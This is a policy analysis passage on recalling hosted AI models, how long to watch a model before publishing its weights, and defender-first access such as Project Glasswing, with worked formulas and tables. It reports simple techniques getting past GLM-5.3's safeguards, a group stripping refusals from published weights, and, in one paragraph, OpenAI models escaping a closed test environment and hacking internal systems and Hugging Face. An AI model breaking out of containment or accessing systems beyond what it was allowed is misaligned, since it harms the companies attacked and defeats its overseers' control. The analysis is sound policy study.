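OpenAI's two experiences with GPT-4o in 2025 show how much users' attachment to a model matters. In April, the company rolled back an update that had made the model flatter people, within days of completing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 29 April that the rollback was finished for free users and that the company hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. They had barely got to know the updated version, and the rollback returned them to the one they were used to.

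In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. The recall was for business reasons, not safety. Willison (2025) noted that there was no notice period, and the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Old conversations with GPT-4o then opened in GPT-5.

Thousands of users complained. Some found GPT-5 colder, and others had built routines that relied on the old models and no longer worked. Several announced they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman maintained that GPT-5 was better in every respect but called the abrupt removal "a mistake", as *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports. By 12 August all paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal.

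The August replacement was newer and, according to OpenAI, more capable, but it caused far more anger than the April return to an older version. By August, people had used GPT-4o for more than a year. A provider that judges a fallback only by its test scores will underestimate what users lose.

A model that flatters users and agrees with them may be harmful for the same reasons they become attached to it, so the users most at risk could be the ones who object most to its removal. Their complaints don't prove that the recall was wrong, but the provider shouldn't ignore them, because someone who relied on the model for company or emotional support may need help coping with its loss.

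### How dependence makes a recall costly

Companies have withdrawn AI models quickly before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it had started posting abuse, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither model had been out long enough for other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers build on it. Fable also lasted only three days, so its suspension is weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to recall a model after three years.

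The cost of an interruption can rise much faster than its length. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) models a company that suddenly has to stop using a piece of software, for instance because of a court order. Unfinished work piles up during the interruption, and the company then has to clear it while new work keeps arriving.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a day and uses a hosted model that lets it handle up to 125. If the provider switches the model off for two days and the insurer has no fallback, 200 claims pile up. Afterwards the insurer can clear only 25 of them a day beyond the new arrivals, so catching up takes eight days. The total waiting time, counting one claim that waits one day as one claim-day, is

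total waiting = ½ × backlog × (days of interruption + days to catch up)

which gives ½ × 200 × (2 + 8) = 1,000 claim-days. The same formula gives the other results:

| Situation | Backlog | Days to catch up | Total waiting (claim-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days, no fallback | 200 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Four days, no fallback | 400 | 16 | 4,000 |
| Two days, but able to handle 200 claims a day afterwards | 200 | 2 | 400 |
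| Two days, with an older model handling 80 claims a day | 40 | 1.6 | 72 |

Doubling the length of the interruption quadruples the total waiting time. An older model that does 80% of the normal work cuts that time by 93% rather than 80%, because the insurer also clears the smaller backlog sooner. These numbers are invented, and the company cases in Eslamimehr's paper also use synthetic data, but the effect holds for any business that has to work through a backlog. A mediocre fallback that works immediately can therefore be worth more than a better one that takes a week to set up.

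#### Older versions, spare capacity and notice

A provider can most easily offer a fallback by keeping older versions running. OpenAI could undo the April update only because it still had the earlier GPT-4o, and Anthropic had Opus 4.8 ready when it withdrew Fable. Since an older version may share the fault, a provider might keep two, one of them with a different design or training.

Older versions take up chips that the provider could use for newer models. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it first offered the model to Plus subscribers, and Altman wrote that the company would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to support it. A recall also sends a popular model's users to another model all at once. Some of the machines that ran the withdrawn model can run the replacement, but the provider needs to have practised the switch. Without enough spare capacity, it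 may have to choose which customers to serve, and it should then put hospitals ahead of low-stakes uses such as making birthday cards.

Advance notice of a planned retirement helps customers because they can test a replacement while the old model still works. Notice is much less useful in an emergency, because a provider that announces on Monday that it will withdraw a dangerous model on Friday gives attackers four days to use it as much as they can. The provider can instead name an emergency replacement years in advance and let customers practise switching to it. It could also switch the current model off for an hour on an agreed date, so that customers find out which of their tools fail.

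In some contracts, the provider promises that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time and must compensate customers if it isn't. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for safety recalls, so that a provider isn't tempted to bring back a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation. They also suggest refunds for customers. A provider that can withdraw a model without paying anything has less reason to prepare fallbacks, so some compensation is probably useful even when the recall is justified.

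Customers can reduce their own dependence. Forrester advises companies to list every workflow that relies on a single model, test a fallback before they need it, and build software that can send requests to different providers. It warns against simply moving to a European or Chinese provider, because that replaces one government's control with another's.

### What a halt time measures

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that a central system can stop the model output of a job (a piece of computing work) within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company describes the system alongside its controls on training its most advanced models. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem, confirm it and decide to give the order, or to find customers another model. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast OpenAI could recall a model from ChatGPT's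 users, let alone restore their service.

Access to Fable ended about four hours and 40 minutes after the order, which could be a long time during an attack. Cutting that delay to 35 seconds would have shortened the 19-day episode by only about 1%, because repair and negotiation took most of the time. A faster shutdown helps most when a model is doing damage every minute, such as when an automated agent is deleting a company's records. For a fault that takes a week to confirm, better monitoring would save more time than a faster shutdown.

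### Who can order a recall

A provider can withdraw its own model at any time if its contracts allow it. Governments' powers are less clear, especially in the United States, which has no dedicated law for recalling AI models. The Commerce Department instead used export controls against Fable under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to an expert quoted by Reuters, this was the first time the department had used its power under that law to control emerging technologies.

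The order led to a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users. With reliable nationality checks, it could have complied while still serving Americans. A future provider with good identity checks might therefore give the government less power over domestic users, but the checks would require collecting much more personal information.

Lawyers also doubt whether the law covers hosted models. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies usually let people use these models remotely instead of exporting them, and that the regulations don't control remote use. The department often sends private letters requiring licences for sales of chips to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner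 in the world. The government withdrew the controls 18 days later, which left the legal question open.

The process has few checks from other parts of government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licences, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties questioned him about acting case by case instead of making general rules. Kessler added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary system in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

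In the European Union, the main power to recall a model belongs to the European Commission. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after Fable was suspended.

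National authorities in the EU can also order companies to withdraw or recall risky AI systems, meaning products built on a model. Data protection regulators have separate powers. In 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. It could keep the service running elsewhere because a provider can estimate users' locations from their internet connections.

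## How long to watch before widening access

A developer can recall a hosted model but not published weights, so it has good reason to watch the model in hosted use before publishing its weights. How much it learns depends on how long it watches and how long harm takes to come to light. In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies published weights after 11 and 14 days of hosted use, which is too short to rule out even fairly frequent harm.

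### What a window can reveal

The quickest evidence comes from the provider's own records. The provider can count attempts to get around its safeguards, see which ones work, and notice uses its testers didn't expect. OpenAI needed a weekend to see that its GPT-4o update flattered people, because the fault showed up in so many conversations. Attempts at misuse are also more common than successful attacks. A provider that records 100 attempts in two weeks knows their rate to within about 20%, even if none has hurt anyone. It still has to guess how many would have led to harm.

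Actual harm takes longer to appear because attackers face delays too. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker who finds such a browser flaw still has to set up the site and wait for victims.

It can take time to notice a harm after it happens. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment, hacked the company's internal systems and then broke into Hugging Face. According to ChinaTalk, this unfolded over many weeks before everyone worked out what had happened. OpenAI was running those models on its own machines, so a stranger's attack with a downloaded model would probably take longer to understand.

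Finally, someone has to connect the harm to a particular model. Axios reports that in August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Victims can often see what an attacker did to their systems without learning which model the attacker used. A provider that hosts the model may find the attacker's use of it in its records, but it has no records of what an attacker does with a private copy.

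### What a quiet window rules out

Suppose that harmful events happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ a day. The chance of seeing none in w days is e^(−λw). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a quiet window, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λw) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / w ≈ 3 / w

If w days pass without an event, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/w a day, because at any higher rate a window that long would be free of events less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results if events take 30 days on average to come to light.

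| Window with no known events | Highest rate not ruled out | Events a year at that rate | Highest rate with a 30-day average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | One every 3.7 days | 99 | One every 14 hours |
| 14 days | One every 4.7 days | 78 | One every 23 hours |
| 264 days | One every 88 days | 4 | One every 78 days |

A developer would have to watch for three years to rule out more than one event a year. The bound also covers only how often events happen, not how much harm each one does. A rate of one every 88 days would be trivial for forged receipts but terrible for attacks that close hospitals.

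Short windows can still be useful. In the earlier example of a three-month hosted window, the developer had a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous model. If it learns of events at the same rate, a two-week window would give it a 17% chance.

### Why the true rate could be higher

The last column assumes that most events come to light fairly soon and a few take much longer (an exponential distribution). If the average delay is m days and people ever detect only a share p of events, the bound becomes

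λ ≈ 3 / (p × [w − m × (1 − e^(−w/m))])

The square brackets give the effective length of each window in days. With m = 30, a 14-day window counts as only 2.8 days because most events in it are still unknown when it ends, while a 264-day window counts as 234 days. If people detect only half of all events, the highest plausible rate doubles in every row.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but attackers can choose when to act. If a developer announces that it will publish the weights in two weeks, a careful criminal can wait and then use a private copy that nobody monitors. The provider may then see little misuse during those two weeks partly because careful criminals are waiting for the release. Less careful criminals may still show up in the records, so the provider learns most about the people who are easiest to catch.

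Hosted use also doesn't show what people will do with modified weights. In late August 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of GLM-5.3. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026), the programmer jyn describes asking Z.ai's hosted version how to build a pipe bomb and getting a refusal. By 4 September, about a week after the release, a group called DealignAI had posted a copy with the refusals removed. The group says its copy refused none of the 320 harmful requests in a test. jyn estimates that the hardware to run the model costs $5,000 to $15,000.

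### GPT-2 and Kimi K3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, on 14 February 2019 but waited 264 days, until 5 November, to publish the largest version because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this delay the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 on the first day and larger ones in May and August, so it could see what people did with weights they were free to modify. Outside researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

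Watching for longer also gives others more time to produce a substitute. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the largest GPT-2 model, so holding back the original then prevented less misuse.

Commey's paper includes a mathematical model of this problem. In its baseline case, a well-resourced attacker takes just over a year on average to get an adequate substitute for a withheld model, with about a 4% chance of getting one within 14 days and a 50% chance within 264 days. These rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why lengthening a window eventually stops making it more useful.

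Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, only 11 days after opening hosted access. That was too short a time to reveal much about harm, but testing offered some reassurance. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 23 July, government testers in Britain and the United States used ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's choice on the target. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20.

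The calculation for quiet windows also applies to these tests. If the tasks are independent and typical, zero successes in 41 tries rules out a success rate above about 7%. The testers could establish this limit without waiting for a real attack, although a patient attacker with better tools might succeed more often.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Before launching GLM-5.3 on 14 August, Z.ai tested it on real software with help from researchers at two Chinese universities and six security companies or laboratories. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that these trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS.

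Z.ai also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, and Mythos completed 247.

Those results showed the model could be dangerous. Z.ai planned to use the next two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. It had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. According to DoNews' *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wanted to limit the model's ability to attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence.

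DoNews reports that every subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan, not just selected security partners, could use the hosted model from the first day, and that several other coding platforms offered early access. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, and Z.ai reserved only the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Z.ai could therefore learn from many ordinary customers, but anyone who wanted a private copy could also try the model before getting one.

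Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. The delay was better than publishing at once. But Z.ai announced on launch day roughly when it would publish the weights, before it could know what the assessment would find. It published them on schedule, on 28 August.

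Independent results came out only afterwards. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Results followed a month later from the security company Irregular, covered in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and from Japan's AI Safety Institute, covered in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

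| Tester | Days after the weights | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 20 | The most capable open-weight model for hacking |
| Anthropic | 32 | Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests |
| Irregular | 62 | It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 63 | More than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code |

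This delay is not unusual. Z.ai published the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.2, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. Testers could start sooner if developers gave them the model before release.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders would benefit too. The techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its tests used simple techniques that Z.ai could have tried in the two weeks before it published the weights. If Z.ai did, it went ahead with publication despite the results.

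NIST notes in its GLM-5.2 assessment that people who host the weights themselves can get around refusals, so better refusals would have had a limited effect. The bypass rate therefore matters mainly for amateurs who download the model and use it without modifying it.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts two chief executives' positions in the dispute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models. Defenders of open models could point out that Hugging Face had recently used one successfully to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the company's questions set off the safety filters of closed models.

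Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued more directly against the warnings. A little over a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of its first Mythos model in April.

A month is not long enough to support that conclusion. Thirty-five days without a known serious attack would still be compatible with an average of one every 12 days, even if every attack came to light immediately. In late October, after a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by his argument but wrote that he had grown nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

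The October flaws don't prove Anthropic right either, because defenders also use AI to search for flaws, and a surge in disclosures can mean that they are finding problems before criminals do. To know how much harm GLM-5.3 has added, someone would have to trace actual attacks to it.

### What developers can learn before release

OpenAI tested what attackers might do with modified weights before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers played the part of a well-funded attacker, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make it as capable as they could in two dangerous areas. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles that involve breaking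 into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high capability. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but did not add much to what they could already do. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model.

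The test exposed nobody outside the company to the modified model, but its result was specific to 2025. An attacker with new training methods or better tools might get more out of the same weights in 2027, and the tests covered only two kinds of harm. A developer can allow for this by requiring a safety margin, so a model that barely passes stays on the developer's servers.

Tests can also stop a hosted release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Although OpenAI could have launched the model, watched it and withdrawn it if necessary, a public trial mostly harms more people once a developer's own tests have revealed a serious fault.

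The break-in at Hugging Face showed that testing has its own risks, since OpenAI had not yet released the models responsible. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills needs an environment the model can't break out of.

### Records and their cost to privacy

A provider can trace harm to a hosted model only while it has the relevant records. Anthropic keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. If incidents take an average of 30 days to discover, with the same spread of delays as before, the data would still exist for about 63% of them. Keeping the data for 90 days would raise that to 95%, but Anthropic would then hold three times as much customer data at any time.

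That data can include medical notes, legal advice and unpublished code. Hackers can steal it from the provider, and courts can demand it. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, whether or not those users consented.

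Commey counts this exposure among the drawbacks of controlled access. It also affects who takes part in a monitoring window. A clinic that isn't allowed to store patient records with an outside company can't use a model on these terms, so the provider learns little about medical use. The provider could reduce the exposure by quickly deleting ordinary conversations and keeping only those its filters flag, but it would then lose the records of attacks the filters missed.

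### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Legal deadlines can shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and giving others a report they can act on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

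| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

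The EU's reporting periods start when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and California's start when a developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. None of these rules shortens the time a hospital takes to notice a break-in or to work out that a model was involved.

Some of the deadlines are also longer than the recent windows. A developer that discovered an incident on the first day of a 14-day window could publish the weights when the window ended and not tell California until the sixteenth day. The state and other companies might therefore not learn of the incident before the release.

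California's law mostly covers catastrophes, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, along with thefts of model weights or losses of control that injure people. It usually wouldn't cover an ordinary fraud or break-in carried out with a hosted model, so a developer that relied on official reports would miss most of the smaller incidents that might warn of a larger one.

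### When to end a window

Proving that severe harm is rare would take years, so a developer can't make the absence of harm its main condition for widening access, but it can ask for evidence that arrives sooner. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have required that simple techniques no longer got past the safeguards, that a version fine-tuned for attacks added little to existing open-weight models, and that independent testers had finished their work. Waiting just for CAISI's assessment would have lengthened the window from 14 days to 34.

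Z.ai might never have met the second condition, because GLM-5.3 scored far higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 even without such fine-tuning. In that case, it could have kept the model hosted, and programmers would still have had most of the benefit. According to Newsroom America's summary, many experts favour this kind of staged approach, in which a model starts closed and access widens as evidence of its safety builds up.

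Developers still need a planned date for widening access. Without one, a cautious company can keep asking for another test while users who need the weights wait and rivals publish substitutes. A minimum observation period also gives slow reports time to arrive. If the evidence is still missing on the planned date, the developer should extend hosted access and explain what it is waiting for. Announcing the conditions for wider access instead of an exact date would also make it harder for attackers to hold off until the observation period ends.

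## Giving defenders access first

In a defender-first window, a developer gives a model to selected defenders before releasing it to the public, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them.

The delay protects people only if those defenders use it to put safeguards in place. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use to share scans. Someone has to confirm the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write and release a patch. Then each hospital has to install it. A hospital that hasn't installed the patch when attackers get a similar model is no safer from that flaw than it would have been without the delay.

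### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model's hacking ability would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's web page for the project, lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

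The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

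Mozilla could fix its flaws quickly because it controls the code and employs people to work on it. Anthropic saw the same advantage among customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses Anthropic's publicly available models. In three weeks, these customers patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were much slower to patch flaws.

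### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) has the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) has the latest ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
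| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

People were the bottleneck at almost every step. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports that went through this check and another 3,225 that came directly from Anthropic and may include false alarms. They had replied to 3,635 reports, so they had probably seen the reports on most of the unpatched flaws.

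Between May and November, maintainers patched about three reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the rest. Some of the remaining reports are mistaken or too minor to need a patch, so the real backlog is smaller. But users must also install a patch after it is released, and Anthropic warns that they may not have done so.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the main criticism of the project. It counts 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws in the meantime. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with 4,866 flaws that maintainers know about but that Anthropic's public ledger doesn't mark as fixed.

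The lower count exaggerates the slowdown. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck used the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September. The dashboard therefore gained 208 patches in two months, while the ledger gained 15.

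VulnCheck also misreads the more than 1,600 findings that the ledger marks as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of the company's own, but VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Other people have sometimes patched flaws before Anthropic reported them, though. Garrity counted 18 such flaws, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

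The complaint about quality is stronger. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only the roughly 17% that outside firms checked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he went through, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Claude also overrates severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

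Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. But maintainers may have fixed the flaws in time, and attackers exploit only about 1% of newly disclosed flaws anyway, so the number is weak evidence about the project.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Open-source maintainers also had too much work, and several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

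By early September, the first reason no longer applied to any of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches recorded by then were for these flaws, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of them. The third reason looks like the most important.

In October, Anthropic tried to get around its own bottleneck in checking reports by offering free scans to open-source projects that are willing to receive unchecked ones (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This gets reports to maintainers sooner but gives them more to check. The number of reports is already reducing defenders' head start. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it gets so many, so attackers can read them as soon as the maintainers can.

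VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute. The public counts leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which could be the larger part of the benefit. On the available evidence, Glasswing has been very good at finding flaws, and quite good at getting them fixed where the finder owns the code. Open-source software hasn't yet received most of the protection.

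### How long the head start lasts

Early access gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of this period by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest needed a security expert with ten years' experience.

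The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for a closed model that had done about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated attack it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

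The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that was somewhat worse at hacking. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker would also have to pay for staff and find a way into the target.

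The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack and raised no alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the lag could be slightly shorter than it looks. The closed models it matched them with came out before Mythos Preview, one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen, and open-weight developers might take longer to repeat a jump like that.

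No later test has given a new estimate of the lag in months, but several suggest how the gap has changed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July. The model scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, six more than GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

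Kimi K3 was therefore 44 points behind on ExploitBench, while about a month later GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by only about 24 points. If results from different testers are comparable, the best open-weight model had closed almost half of the gap in that time. At a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3 did not quite match it, at least on this test, but it was close enough that a defender who planned on having a full year would have been wrong.

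Anthropic gave its own, slightly longer forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026). It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

### Who has to wait

A lag between models tells a developer how soon a substitute will exist, but some people can use a substitute sooner than others. Commey built a model around this difference. It compares four policies for a model that is useful for both attack and defence:

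- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model now, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately, with few restrictions.

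Three groups then use the model or look for a substitute. Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies or large criminal groups, can steal weights, copy a hosted model by distillation, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers misuse a model only if it is easy to get. Defenders are many separate organisations and software maintainers.

A planner chooses the policy with the highest value of

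W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b − h(G) − u] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of ordinary use, including privacy and competition, and u is the yearly harm from opportunistic attackers. I is a one-time cost for losses that come from being unable to take the weights back, and ρ is the discount rate. The remaining term, h(G), is the yearly harm that results from the gap in capability between well-resourced attackers and defenders:

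G = G₀ + q_A × X_A − (q_D + η × n) × X_D

G₀ is the gap before anyone has the model. X_A switches from 0 to 1 when the attackers can use the model or a substitute, and X_D does the same for the defenders. The model adds q_A to the attackers' capability and q_D to the defenders'. η × n is the extra protection from many defenders taking part, where n measures how many the policy reaches. Harm rises faster than the gap, so one large gap does more damage than several small ones.

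In Commey's baseline, default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but also hinder defenders, reducing their gain by 13%. Well-resourced attackers remove the safeguards. Each year of delay under a defender-first window also has a downside.

#### Why a restriction can hold defenders back more

In the baseline case, Commey assumes that without a public release, defenders take an average of 1.43 years to get an adequate substitute, while well-resourced attackers take just over a year. A hospital, for example, can't steal weights or buy a stolen account, and it may need a lawyer's approval even to use a free foreign model.

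On those assumptions, after one year of restriction the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have given both groups the model, raising the attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. This calculation applies the marginal-harm argument to each group separately.

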